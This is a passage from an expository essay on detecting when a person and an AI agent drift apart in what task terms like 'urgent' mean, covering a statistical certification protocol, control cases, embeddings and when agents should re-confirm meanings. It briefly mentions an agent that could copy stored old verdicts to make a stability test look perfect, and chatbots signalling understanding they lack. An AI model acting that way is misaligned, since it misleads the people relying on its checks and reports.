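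A person and a deployed agent can also adapt to each other, but only the person's learning lasts, whereas both agents in the picture game stored what they had learned in their weights. Suppose the person corrects several labels, and by April both treat "urgent" as covering slow reports. If compaction then removes those corrections, the agent may go back to its usual meaning while the person keeps the new one. The two would then use the word differently, even though neither the person nor the model had changed that day.

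## How to test whether two parties still mean the same thing

To check whether they still use a term the same way, a person and an agent can judge the same tickets separately and compare their verdicts. A handful of tickets isn't enough, because two parties who disagree about one ticket in twenty will still agree on all of ten random tickets about 60% of the time. Schoenegger and colleagues designed a protocol in which two agents judge a sample of shared cases. The protocol certifies a term for use between them only if the sample is good evidence that they rarely contradict each other.

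### Certifying a term

The protocol handles one term at a time:

1. Someone assembles cases that both agents can see and gives each case a permanent identifier.
2. For each case, each agent answers that the term applies, that it doesn't, or neither. The answers go into a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.
3. The protocol counts *n*, the cases on which at least one agent gave a yes or a no, and *k*, the cases on which both did (joint verdicts). It also counts *c*, the joint verdicts on which one agent said yes and the other no.
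4. It calculates *u*, an upper bound on how often the agents would contradict each other over all cases of this kind.
5. It certifies the term if *u* is no higher than a chosen threshold and the coverage, *k*/*n*, is no lower than a chosen minimum.

For decisions on which they need to agree, the agents then rely only on certified terms.

The bound comes from a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

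*u* = [*p̂* + *z*²/(2*k*) + *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*k* + *z*²/(4*k*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*k*)

Here *p̂* is the observed contradiction rate, *c*/*k*, and *z* is set by the confidence level we want (1.645 for 95%). If there are no contradictions, *p̂* is 0 and the formula simplifies to *z*²/(*k* + *z*²). With a threshold of 5%, *k* must be at least 2.71/0.05 − 2.71 ≈ 51.4, so we need 52 joint verdicts on a term, or 87 if there is a single contradiction.

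| Contradictions | Joint verdicts needed (Wilson bound) | Joint verdicts needed (exact bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 59 |
| 1 | 87 | 93 |
| 2 | 118 | 124 |

In the ticket example, the person and the agent agreed on all 100 tickets in January. This gives a bound of 2.6%, so "urgent" would have passed. In June they disagreed on 14, which gives a bound of 21%, so it would have failed.

The last column of the table uses the exact method because Wilson's formula is an approximation. Krishnamoorthy and Peng, in *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion*, note that its intervals can miss the true value more often than their stated confidence allows. If two agents contradict each other on 5% of cases, they will still agree on 52 cases in a row 6.9% of the time, which is above the stated error rate of 5%. The exact method never exceeds the stated rate, and here it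 requires only six or seven more verdicts.

### What a certificate can miss

The contradiction rate is a share of all cases, so a term that seldom applies can pass even if the parties never agree on when it does. Suppose the person calls 3 tickets in 100 a "data breach" and the agent never uses the label. In 400 tickets, they contradict each other 12 times. The upper bound on the contradiction rate is then 4.7%, which is low enough for the protocol to certify the term. For rare terms, it makes sense to also measure disagreement among only the cases to which at least one party applies the term. In this example, the two disagree on all 12 of those cases.

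Neutral answers cause a similar problem, because a case on which one agent says yes and the other has no opinion doesn't count as a contradiction. The minimum coverage is meant to limit this, but Schoenegger and colleagues set it at 10% in their simulations. A term could then pass even if only one agent gave a verdict in nine out of ten cases. They also point out that "high" and "risk" might each pass while the two agents still disagree about "high-risk".

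### Simulated agents and two small models

Schoenegger and colleagues first tried the protocol on simulated agents with six colour words. Each run used 400 cases for certification and another 600 to measure disagreement afterwards. Random noise turned 5% of verdicts neutral and reversed 1% of the rest.

| Simulated condition | Disagreement using all terms | Disagreement using certified terms | Terms certified, out of 6 |
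|---|---|---|---|
| Same meanings, noise only | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| One agent differs on some terms | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Unrelated random meanings | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

The protocol kept disagreement near 2% mainly by removing terms. In 95 of the 100 runs with random meanings, it correctly certified none of the six terms, which left the agents without any of them to use. It also rejected about two of the six terms when both agents meant exactly the same by them, because noise alone produced too many contradictions for the sample. A person who sorts tickets a little inconsistently would cause the same kind of false rejection.

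A further 50-round simulation changed one agent's meaning at round 10. When the list of certified terms stayed fixed, disagreement on those terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. That average is still under 5%, so someone watching only the overall figure might not have worried.

Recertification tests each certified term again at intervals, using fresh cases, and withdraws the certificate if the term fails. This removed the term that had drifted and brought disagreement back to about 2%, but it also reduced the average number of certified terms from 4.4 to 3.5. To restore a term, the agents renegotiate it. The agent with more yes-or-no verdicts on record becomes the reference, the other adopts its usage, and the protocol tests the term again. In the simulation, renegotiation raised the average to 4.0 terms.

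The rule for choosing the reference wouldn't suit a person and an agent. The agent can judge thousands of tickets while the person judges fifty, so the rule would nearly always select the agent's meaning. If the agent is the one that has drifted, renegotiation would then make the person's meaning drift too.

Schoenegger and colleagues trained two versions of a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to apply six content-moderation labels differently. Only "benign" and "sensitive" passed a threshold of 6%. Disagreement on 50 new cases was 5.3% with all six labels and 2.6% with those two, a reduction of 51%. Two labels on 50 cases allow at most 100 comparisons, so the 2.6% probably represents at most two or three contradictions. The agents also lost "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate", which moderators could hardly do their job without.

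All of these tests were between agents. Nobody has yet reported running the protocol between a person and an agent. People's verdicts are slower, less consistent and much more expensive than agents' verdicts.

### Saving the person's time

If the person needs a minute per ticket, certifying "urgent" takes at least 52 minutes. Ten terms would take nearly nine hours, and recertifying them monthly would take that long each time. Harder material takes longer. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), people took about six minutes per text to label techniques of social influence and answer related questions.

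The simplest way to reduce the work of testing is to test only the few terms that affect how tickets are handled. "Urgent" affects who has to wait, for example, while a label such as "general question" may have no effect. The person can also judge several terms in one reading of each ticket. Many judgments already exist because the person labels tickets as part of their normal work, but these count only if the person made them before seeing the agent's label.

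Testing also takes fewer tickets if it stops as soon as a term fails. Suppose the plan is to judge 87 tickets and allow one contradiction. The term fails at the second contradiction, which comes after about 14 tickets on average if the gap is 14 in 100. Because testing stops early only when a term has already failed, stopping early can never certify a bad term.

Stopping early because the results look good raises the chance that a term passes by luck. Suppose the person checks the bound after 52 tickets, continues to 87 if the term hasn't passed, and then to 118. If the true contradiction rate is 5%, the term will pass at one of these points about 12% of the time, because each check gives it another chance. Anyone who wants to check repeatedly needs a bound that stays valid however often they check. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*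 (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides one for settings where a model labels everything and people check some of it. On votes between pairs of chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to narrow a rate to a range 10 percentage points wide, 21% fewer than the next best method. That saving matters to a company with paid labellers, but one person with a ticket queue would do better to fix the number of tickets in advance.

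The person can also concentrate on borderline cases, where disagreement is most likely. Suppose 28 of the 100 old tickets are borderline and contain all 14 disagreements. A random sample of 30 tickets would include about four of the disagreements, while a sample of 20 borderline tickets and 10 clear ones would include about ten.

But ten contradictions in 30 tickets is 33%, while the actual gap is 14%. The sample is no longer typical of the queue, so putting the simple rate into Wilson's formula doesn't give a useful bound. *Active Testing* (2021) corrects for this by choosing cases with known probabilities and weighting the results accordingly. Here half of the 20 borderline tickets and none of the 10 clear ones produced a contradiction. Borderline tickets make up 28% of the queue, so the weighted rate is 0.28 × 50% + 0.72 × 0% = 14%. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi,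 Kilian and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's predictions to make such estimates more precise. It also gives every case some chance of selection, because otherwise a disagreement about a supposedly clear kind of ticket would never show up.

If the agent chooses the boundary cases, it can run each ticket several times and pick those on which its answers vary, but these lie near its own boundary. It would miss the ten tickets that the person has added since January if it consistently calls them routine. Boundary cases are good for finding a gap as long as the person helps to pick them, but certifying that a gap is small requires random or properly weighted cases.

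### Old tickets with stored verdicts

The protocol misses joint drift because it doesn't compare either party's answers with their earlier ones. If both mark the same 30 tickets urgent in June, the bound is 2.6%, as it was in January, and "urgent" passes the test even if both parties have changed what they mean by it.

The 100 January tickets can fill this gap as control cases if someone stored the first verdicts, because each party's new verdicts can then be compared with its own old ones. The numbers below show how many verdicts out of 100 changed or conflicted.

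| What has happened by June | Person against agent | Person against own January verdicts | Agent against own January verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two moved apart | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| The two moved together | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More urgent tickets are arriving, but no standard has changed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row also matters because the manager who sees more tickets marked urgent can't tell from the live queue whether the tickets or the judges have changed. The Duke researchers used their repeated research idea to tell these two kinds of change apart.

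Markiewicz and colleagues found that agreement between people can stay almost the same while they change how they use the labels. Each of 25 people labelled techniques in 30 dialogues, worked through about 174 others, and then labelled the first 30 again. The total number of labels was almost the same the second time (1,816, down from 1,821), and so was agreement between people (0.327, up from 0.319, where 1 is perfect). But on average only 65% of the labels for a technique were still in place. "Liking" had lost a quarter of its labels, often to "Labeling", which had gained 46%. The researchers think the annotators were learning to tell similar techniques apart.

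Judging control cases takes an agent very little effort. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark student essays and compared five pairs of model versions. All five version changes made the marking stricter or more lenient, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Marking the same 20 essays again was enough to detect four of the five changes, and detecting the smallest took about 100 essays. Yes-or-no verdicts carry less information than marks out of 1,000, so 20 random tickets would be too few. There would be only about a 60% chance that they included any of the four tickets on which the agent has changed its verdict.

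A related method works on live tickets. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026) compares human reviewers' scores with a machine's scores for the same papers. The machine's scoring rule stays the same every year, so if the human scores move and the machine's don't, the reviewers have changed. The machine can be wrong, provided it is wrong in the same way each year. A support team could keep a copy of the January agent and run it on each month's tickets. If the share of tickets the person marks urgent rises from 20% to 30% while the copy's share stays at 20%, the person is probably using "urgent" more broadly. The copy becomes less reliable when new tickets are unlike any from January.

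### When a changed verdict is only noise

Control cases also pick up people's random inconsistency, which can be large. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports an extreme example. An expert divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and gave each episode one of seven labels, then repeated the task at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Although the expert had invented the labels, agreement between the rounds was only 0.17 to 0.29, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Many of the changes came from starting the same sequence of labels one episode earlier or later. The example involves only one reader and an unusually open-ended task, but it shows that a changed label can be weak evidence of what the label means to the person.

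The person should therefore judge the control cases twice at the start, a few days apart. If 8 of the 100 verdicts change within a week in January, 10 changes by June are unremarkable, unless nearly all go the same way. If only one changes in January, 10 changes by June are good evidence of drift. Few researchers take this step. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research reported whether annotators agreed with themselves over time.

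Control cases also work badly if the judge recognises them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people compared pairs of responses, and some pairs came back after a long delay with the two responses in reverse order. Old tickets could return with new names and dates, mixed into the ordinary queue. The person would then also judge them like any other ticket, without the extra care people take in a test. The agent needs similar precautions, because if its notes contain the January tickets with their verdicts, it can copy the old answers, and the test will show perfect stability.

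A set of control cases also becomes less useful over time. Tickets about a screen that the company has since removed are hard to judge by any standard, and no January ticket resembles the disk forecast from April. The parties can add new control cases as they arise, but each one can reveal only changes that come after its first verdict.

### Corrections, embeddings and model judges

Joint verdicts take a lot of effort, so people look for signals that the work already produces, most obviously how often the person corrects the agent. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, study an agent that conducts job interviews and treat complaints as a selected signal, because only some of the people who experience a failure report it, and that share can change. For the ticket pair, corrections are good evidence of a gap in meaning, but a lack of corrections shows very little, because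 their number depends on how many disagreements there are, how many the person sees, and how many the person bothers to correct. If the person opens only the tickets the agent has marked urgent, they see none of the 14 disagreements and correct nothing.

Embeddings can at least cover all the text. Russell (2026), in *When Workflows Stay Stable but Meaning Moves in Agentic Analyst Pipelines*, tested them on news monitoring, where an alert can keep its name while the reports behind it go from describing an accident to describing an attack. The test used 1,032 headlines with short extracts, grouped into 37 daily windows. Two people judged whether the framing had changed since the previous window, and after settling their disagreements, they marked 17 windows as changed.

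The best automatic measure ranked windows by how far their embeddings had moved from the first window's and by how many key terms had changed since the previous window, then multiplied the two ranks. Given one window with a change and one without, it scored the changed one higher 91% of the time. Language models that read the same text did worse. The best of them, GPT-5.5 when it had to answer yes or no, raised no false alarms but missed 8 of the 17 changes. Its score on the same scale is 76%, the average of the share of changes it caught (9/17) and the share of non-changes it left alone (20/20). DeepSeek V4 Pro, which could also answer "uncertain", agreed with the reference less often than expected by chance.

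The difference is large, but Russell compared about ten measures on only 37 windows, so the best-scoring one probably looks better than it is. The advantage may also depend on the task. When the news changes how it frames an event, it uses new words, and embeddings register those words.

Two parties can mean different things by a task term without either of them using new words. The agent's 16 urgent tickets, and the sentences it writes about them, look much like the person's 30. They disagree about the other 14 tickets, but the agent doesn't use the word there, so those tickets add nothing to the embedding of its usage. To find the gap, someone has to check the cases where the word is missing.

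A model can also give verdicts in the person's place. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a way to do this when testing a model's failure rate. A model judges a large set of outputs, and people label a small set. The small set shows how often the model judge detects real failures and how often it raises false alarms. The calculation then allows for both kinds of error and for the uncertainty from having so few human labels. The pair could use a stand-in for the person in the same way, but they would need new labels from the person whenever the person's standard might have changed, and they are running the test to find out whether it has.

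Comparing written definitions may take even less effort, especially with software, but the result can be misleading. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) tested this with the rules for who may join a clinical trial. One agent turned the rules into a formal specification, another wrote an implementation, and a program called a verifier checked one against the other. Even when both agents used the same model, they disagreed on about 41% of the documents evaluated for meaning. The verifier's approval was not reliable evidence of agreement, because it could come from a shortcut in how the specification and implementation fitted together.

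### Terms that cover the same cases

Verdicts on cases are better evidence than any of these signals, but they may not capture everything we mean by "meaning". Schoenegger and colleagues take their approach from the philosopher Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist can try the word out in different situations and note when the speaker assents or dissents. Quine called this pattern the word's stimulus meaning and defined it for one speaker at one time, so it suits the study of change. The protocol replaces the sensory stimulation in Quine's version with public cases that two agents can both judge.

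Quine's example also shows that two speakers can have the same pattern of assent and still mean different things. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so is an attached part of a rabbit, so a speaker who meant "attached rabbit part" by "gavagai" would assent on exactly the same occasions as one who meant "rabbit". Philosophers often use a more ordinary pair, "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys", which plainly differ in meaning even though they supposedly cover the same animals.

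Suppose every customer on an annual plan has phone support and nobody else does. The person uses "priority" to mean customers on an annual plan, and the agent uses it to mean customers with phone support. They will agree on every ticket, however many they label, so the term will pass the protocol's test. That is the right result for deciding which tickets to answer first, because no customer waits longer as a result of the difference in meaning.

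The difference starts to matter when the agent does more than sort. If it writes to a customer, "You are getting a quick reply because you have phone support", it gives a reason that the company doesn't recognise. If the person asks how many priority tickets there would be without the annual plan, the agent may answer that the number would stay the same. And if the company starts selling phone support separately, the two will disagree about the customers who buy it, as they did about the free user who got locked out. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) examines a similar situation by letting simulated agents settle on signals that let them coordinate as well as possible, then giving them new partners to test whether differences in interpretation that were harmless before can now make them fail.

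Such differences may be common between people and models. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the kinds of features that people and 21 language models connect with abstract words. The models resembled people much less than people resembled one another, and larger models were not reliably closer to people. The study didn't test whether people and models would also sort cases differently, but parties that rely on different features have more ways to disagree about an unfamiliar case.

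Invented cases can reveal some of these differences early. A made-up ticket from a customer with a monthly plan and phone support can distinguish the two senses of "priority" in a minute, before the company sells such a plan. Somebody has to think of the second sense first, which is easier if they look for features that have always occurred together in the old tickets. No invented case can distinguish "rabbit" from "attached rabbit part", because one can't occur without the other, but that difference will never matter for sorting.

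## When and how an agent should re-confirm a meaning

Few pairs will have time to test their terms every week, but the agent can ask about a term between tests. Re-confirmation means checking with the other party that a term already in use still means the same thing. Most research on questions from AI systems is about clarification, in which the system asks for something the person has never said, so its results apply only partly to re-confirmation.

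### The argument for asking

The argument for re-confirming a meaning has four premises: meanings change, the parties often don't notice, acting on the wrong meaning has serious consequences, and asking reveals the difference. Each premise faces a serious objection.

An agent has reason to re-confirm a term if there is a fair chance that it and the person now mean different things by it, even if neither meaning has changed. A question about today's tickets uncovers a mismatch from January as well as one that began in May. If the person's standard has changed through learning, the agent also hears the better standard. Meanings may not move much, however. The Duke researchers' ratings of an unchanged idea did not shift detectably on average, and some pairs disagree about a term from the first day. This is a reason against asking about every term on a fixed schedule.

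People correct AI systems all the time, but a correction often fails to end the misunderstanding. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, classified turns in conversation logs. People were repairing a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with chatbots, compared with 3% when another person played the assistant, though the tasks differed. On one platform, the chance that a turn dealt with a misunderstanding was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% when the turn before it had done so.

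People also see fewer individual decisions as a collaboration goes on. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns rather than 5%, so they were still paying attention. People who supervise this way probably notice an agent heading in the wrong direction more easily than one that leaves a few tickets unmarked.

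Misunderstanding a term often does little harm. A support team can move a misplaced ticket up the queue, and Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible. But an agent that misunderstands a term repeats the mistake every time that kind of ticket arrives, and correcting the queue doesn't undo the customers' wait. Because the harm is small for some terms and not others, the agent needs to consider how large it could be before deciding whether to ask.

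The most troubling evidence is about how answering questions affects people. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, asked 180 people to make everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. An AI assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Everyone then saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement in the task description.

People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and more satisfied. But they spent less time reviewing its recommendations, asked for fewer changes, and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including wrong ones. They accepted errors most readily in the part of the decision that a question had covered. For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wanted to install a lock themselves and follow their answer, but still miss the one-week deadline for installation.

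Some of this effect may come from the recommendations suiting people better, since they followed the preferences people had just given. Still, a person who has just told the agent that the two of them agree on what "urgent" means may check the queue less carefully that afternoon. The agent's question therefore has to be able to reveal disagreement. If the agent asks for the person's verdict on a particular ticket, the answer can contradict its own verdict and show both of them that they differ.

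### A rule for when to ask

An agent should ask when

*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance of a mismatch, *L* is the loss from acting on it, *r* is the chance that asking reveals it, and *c* is the loss from asking. If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, a mismatch remains only when the question fails to reveal it, so the expected loss is *p*(1 − *r*)*L* + *c*. Asking therefore lowers the expected loss exactly when *prL* exceeds *c*.

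Suppose *p* is 0.14, *r* is 0.8 and a question takes three minutes of the person's time. If a mismatch would waste 60 minutes, asking saves 0.14 × 60 × 0.8 ≈ 6.7 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. If it would waste 20 minutes, asking saves only 2.2 minutes, so the agent should carry on. Asking breaks even when a mismatch would waste about 27 minutes.

*L* should cover every ticket that the answer will affect before the next check. If one mistake wastes 20 minutes and three tickets of the same kind will arrive before then, *L* is 60 minutes and the question is worth the time it takes.

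This rule is a simple case of the value of information, an idea from decision theory. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the general version to language models. For each question it could ask, the model estimates how likely each answer is and how good its best action would be after hearing it. It then subtracts the value of acting immediately and a penalty for asking from the expected value of acting after the answer. If no question has a positive result, the model acts. Across four kinds of task and several penalty sizes, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One task combined guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10, so the same uncertainty could justify a question about the disease but not about the animal.

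Agents also respond to a plain description of *c*. In *LHAW* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 64.9% of the checkpoints in a set of tasks when its instructions described the user as a supervisor. It completed 56% when the instructions described a busy executive to be interrupted only to avoid a factual failure, but the gain per question rose from 0.09% to 0.13%. The agent apparently kept asking its more useful questions and dropped some others that would have helped.

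### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats a frequent small loss and a rare disaster as equal if their average losses are the same. But a company can recover from many late replies and perhaps not from deleting its customers' data once. For steps that nobody can undo, always requiring the agent to ask is safer than relying on a calculation.

The agent's estimate of *p* may also be poor, because a definition that has lost an exception still looks complete. The agent can estimate *p* better from evidence outside its current notes, such as the result of the last test, the number of recent corrections, or the time since anyone last confirmed the term.

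The rule also assumes that an unsuccessful question leaves the agent's understanding unchanged, but a careless answer can mislead an agent that was right. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) account for this in *CAPTURE*, which studies agents that follow a user's changing preferences. They prove that asking beats deciding alone when the penalty for asking plus the error rate of the answer is below the error rate without asking. If the agent alone would be wrong on 14% of tickets, but a hurried person's answers would mislead it on 20%, an agent that always followed those answers would do worse by asking, however large *L* was.

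Finally, an agent usually has options besides asking and carrying on. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which an agent can search the records first, do other work while its question waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and a search finds it 80% of the time if it is there. The first search has a 40% chance of success. If it fails, a second has only about a 13% chance, so asking soon becomes the better option. An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking earlier, because it loses less time while it waits.

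When several agents share one person, each question delays the others. Wang and colleagues prove that no policy that looks at each task separately is always optimal. In simulations, their method, which estimates how pairs of tasks delay each other, cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask.

The model assumes that whatever the agent finds in the records is correct, which is doubtful for a term that has drifted. A search can recover a January definition that the agent has lost, but it can't show that the person has since begun to use the term differently.

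### How often agents ask and what they gain

Older chatbots rarely asked for clarification. In Shaikh and colleagues' logs, they did so in 2% of their turns, while users did so in 6% of theirs. The low rate alone isn't a fault, because people playing the assistant in another set of conversations also asked in only 2% of turns, yet their users had far fewer misunderstandings to repair.

The researchers also built a test from 1,740 real opening requests. Depending on the request, a model should ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or answer. Models from 2024 and early 2025 chose correctly 23% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. They nearly always answered, so they chose correctly for 96% of the requests that needed no question but only about 2% of the rest. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, reached 54% when a second model predicted trouble and added an instruction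 to ask. Similar predictions had helped to select the test requests, so this result may overstate how well the method works.

Newer agents differ widely in how often they ask questions. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, tested three models on 100 sessions of office work each, with something missing from the instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through.

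Claude Code stops to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests some sensitivity to its own uncertainty. In Anthropic's classification of these stops, 35% offered the user a choice between approaches and 13% sought to clarify a vague request. Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Its list of common reasons does not include checking whether an earlier agreement still holds. Yet agreements do change during the work, since 5% of people's interruptions were to change the requirements.

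Asking can greatly improve results when important information is missing. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 paid software jobs from the freelance site Upwork into tasks with incomplete requests. The agent could question a simulated client without limit, but only before it began to program.

| Model | Tasks passed without questions | After questions | With full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
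| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the nine models after asking questions, at 67%. Part of the improvement comes from the study's design, because the tests expected specific inputs and outputs that the request often left out. The simulated client also never became impatient, and another model checked its replies before the agent saw them. A busy person would give shorter and less accurate answers.

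An agent can misunderstand a requirement even after a person has fully explained it. Li and colleagues questioned each model about the requirements after it had finished talking to the client. Each model still answered incorrectly for between 2.8% and 6.4% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained. After asking what "urgent" means, an agent should therefore apply the answer to another ticket and show the person the result.

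### Three questions about one ticket

Suppose a customer complains that their sales reports take two minutes to load. The person working with the agent has come to treat such tickets as urgent, but the agent still leaves them until the next day, and neither knows that the other treats them differently.

| The agent's question | Likely answer | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Do we still agree on 'urgent'?" | "Yes" | Almost nothing |
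| "Is a ticket still urgent if the customer can't use a paid feature and has no workaround?" | "Yes" | The person accepts the wording, but perhaps not the agent's reading of it |
| "These reports take two minutes to load. Should someone answer today, or can it wait until tomorrow?" | "Today" | The two sides treat slow reports differently |

To answer the first question properly, the person would have to know how the agent applies "urgent". They know only their own use of the word and assume the agent's is the same, which is what the question is meant to check. "Yes" is also the easier answer, because it lets everyone get back to work without an explanation. The agent, too, may signal understanding it doesn't have. Shaikh and colleagues found that chatbots produced too many acknowledgements such as "I understand", which gave users a false sense that the system had understood them.

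Under this rule, the general question is worth little. If it reveals a mismatch only 5% of the time and *L* is 60 minutes, asking it saves an average of 0.14 × 60 × 0.05 = 0.42 minutes, or about 25 seconds, so it isn't worth asking if it takes even thirty seconds of the person's time.

Restating the definition works better when the agent has lost something obvious, such as an exception, because an attentive person may notice that it's missing. It works less well when the person and the agent read the same words differently. For example, if the definition of "urgent" includes reports that people "can't use," the person can take that to include a report that is too slow to wait for, while the agent takes it to mean only a report that won't open.

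Asking about a specific ticket leaves less room for two readings of a term. The agent should ask for the person's verdict before giving its own, since people tend to go along with a proposal that seems reasonable. It should also ask what to do with the ticket, such as "Should this be done today or tomorrow?", because "Is this urgent?" might get a quick answer about the label without settling the decision that depends on it.

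This kind of question covers only one kind of ticket, so the choice of ticket matters. The person's behaviour is a better guide to that choice than the agent's hesitation. If the person replied the same day to the last three customers who had slow reports, the agent has a good reason to ask about the fourth.

### When to check

Compaction is the easiest trigger to handle because the agent can often do it without asking the person. Before the software discards the old record, the agent can compare the new summary with the last confirmed definition and restore any missing words. It needs to ask only if no reliable wording remains.

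After a long gap, the person's standard may have changed and the agent's context may have lost detail. In Hossain and colleagues' system, also called *CAPTURE*, confidence in a stored preference fades from the day someone last confirmed it. Before a further learned adjustment, confidence halves after about 69 days for a lasting preference, 7 days for one tied to a project and a day and a half for a passing goal. The researchers chose these rates using simulated users, so a support team shouldn't copy them. It could still give each definition a date after which the agent checks it.

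A new participant, whether a colleague who joins the team or a new version of the model, has never agreed to the pair's terms, even if everyone uses the same words. The newcomer can judge a few old tickets before seeing the recorded verdicts. Comparing the two shows where their interpretations differ without taking up the original person's time.

When a new kind of case comes up, such as a forecast that a disk will fill up, the agent can ask about that case alone. The person doesn't have to reconsider the whole definition, and their answer gives the agent its first precedent for cases of that kind.

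The agent should confirm what a term means before an irreversible step, even if the meaning seems settled. For example, before deleting the data of every "inactive" customer, it could show the person two borderline accounts from the list. Across agents in general, this would cause few interruptions if only 0.8% of actions are irreversible. But Anthropic counts emailing a customer as irreversible, and a support agent may do that all day. A team using such an agent would have to require confirmation only for steps with serious consequences.

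The timing of a clarification within a task also matters. Gulati and colleagues gave agents the missing information at fixed points, without waiting for them to ask. When the goal was unclear, agents that got the information a tenth of the way through succeeded in at least one of three attempts on 78% of tasks. This fell to 50% when they got it 30% of the way through and 44% at the halfway point, compared with 40% when they never got it. The researchers conclude that clarifying a goal loses nearly all its value after the first tenth of the task, but clarifying it at 30% still provided about a quarter of the gain from clarifying it at 10%.

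A missing rule or threshold is closer to a definition of "urgent". In programming tasks, agents succeeded on 81% of tasks when they got such a rule a tenth of the way through, 68% when they got it nine tenths of the way through, and 56% when they never got it. A late question about a rule can therefore be worthwhile, although the number of tasks was small and the result conflicts with the paper's broader statement that clarification of any type after the midpoint is worse than none. In a ticket queue, the harm from a late answer depends mostly on how many tickets the agent has already handled, so it makes sense to ask before a large batch.

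### Keeping the answer

An answer helps only until the agent loses it. A glossary can preserve it, provided that it contains more than definitions. An entry for "urgent" might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Definition, in the person's words | The customer can't use something they pay for, unless they have a workaround |
| Decided cases | PDF export fails but Word export works: not urgent (14 January). Reports take two minutes to load: urgent (9 June) |
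| Open cases | Someone on a free trial reports a security flaw |
| Earlier use | Slow reports were routine before 9 June |
| Last confirmed | 9 June, on two tickets |

The decided cases clarify the definition, since it would otherwise be unclear whether "can't use" covers the slow reports. The agent can use the dates to know when to check again, and a manager comparing March with July can see from them that part of the rise in urgent tickets came from a new standard. Without the dates, the glossary would become outdated, as other instruction files do.

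The list of open cases resembles the record in *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data*, which sorts possible pacts into settled, under negotiation and ruled out. The system plays the matcher in recorded tangram games. It searches the web for pictures that fit the director's words and compares them with the 12 figures. If several figures match, the possible pacts stay under negotiation, and later descriptions can narrow them down. When only one figure matches, the system settles on it and rules out the others. In one example, "lady facing right, diamond head" fits two figures, and adding "pointy feet" leaves only one.

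The system picked the right figure from a single description 41.66% of the time, compared with about 77% to 80% for people and 8% for random guessing. Some of the web searches had returned the tangrams themselves, and accuracy fell to 29.2% when those pictures were filtered out. An earlier version of the work, *A Multimodal Framework for Aligning Human Linguistic Descriptions with Visual Perceptual Data* (Bingham, 2026), reported that the system beat people, but it listed their 20% error rate as their accuracy. The later paper withdraws the claim.

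These scores mainly measure how well the system recognises pictures, so they don't show whether keeping the three lists helps a pair work together. The system also never asks a question and cannot reopen a pact once it has settled it. An agent that keeps a record over a long collaboration needs to be able to do both, or early mistakes and meanings the person has since abandoned will become permanent.

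### Whose meaning should prevail

Once a question has revealed a difference in meaning, someone has to decide which meaning to use. Other people may have relied on the older one, which is a reason to keep it. If the company's contracts promise an answer to urgent tickets within an hour, customers signed them under the older meaning of "urgent," and a manager hired staff to match. But the older meaning may reflect what the person knew before they had seen many tickets.

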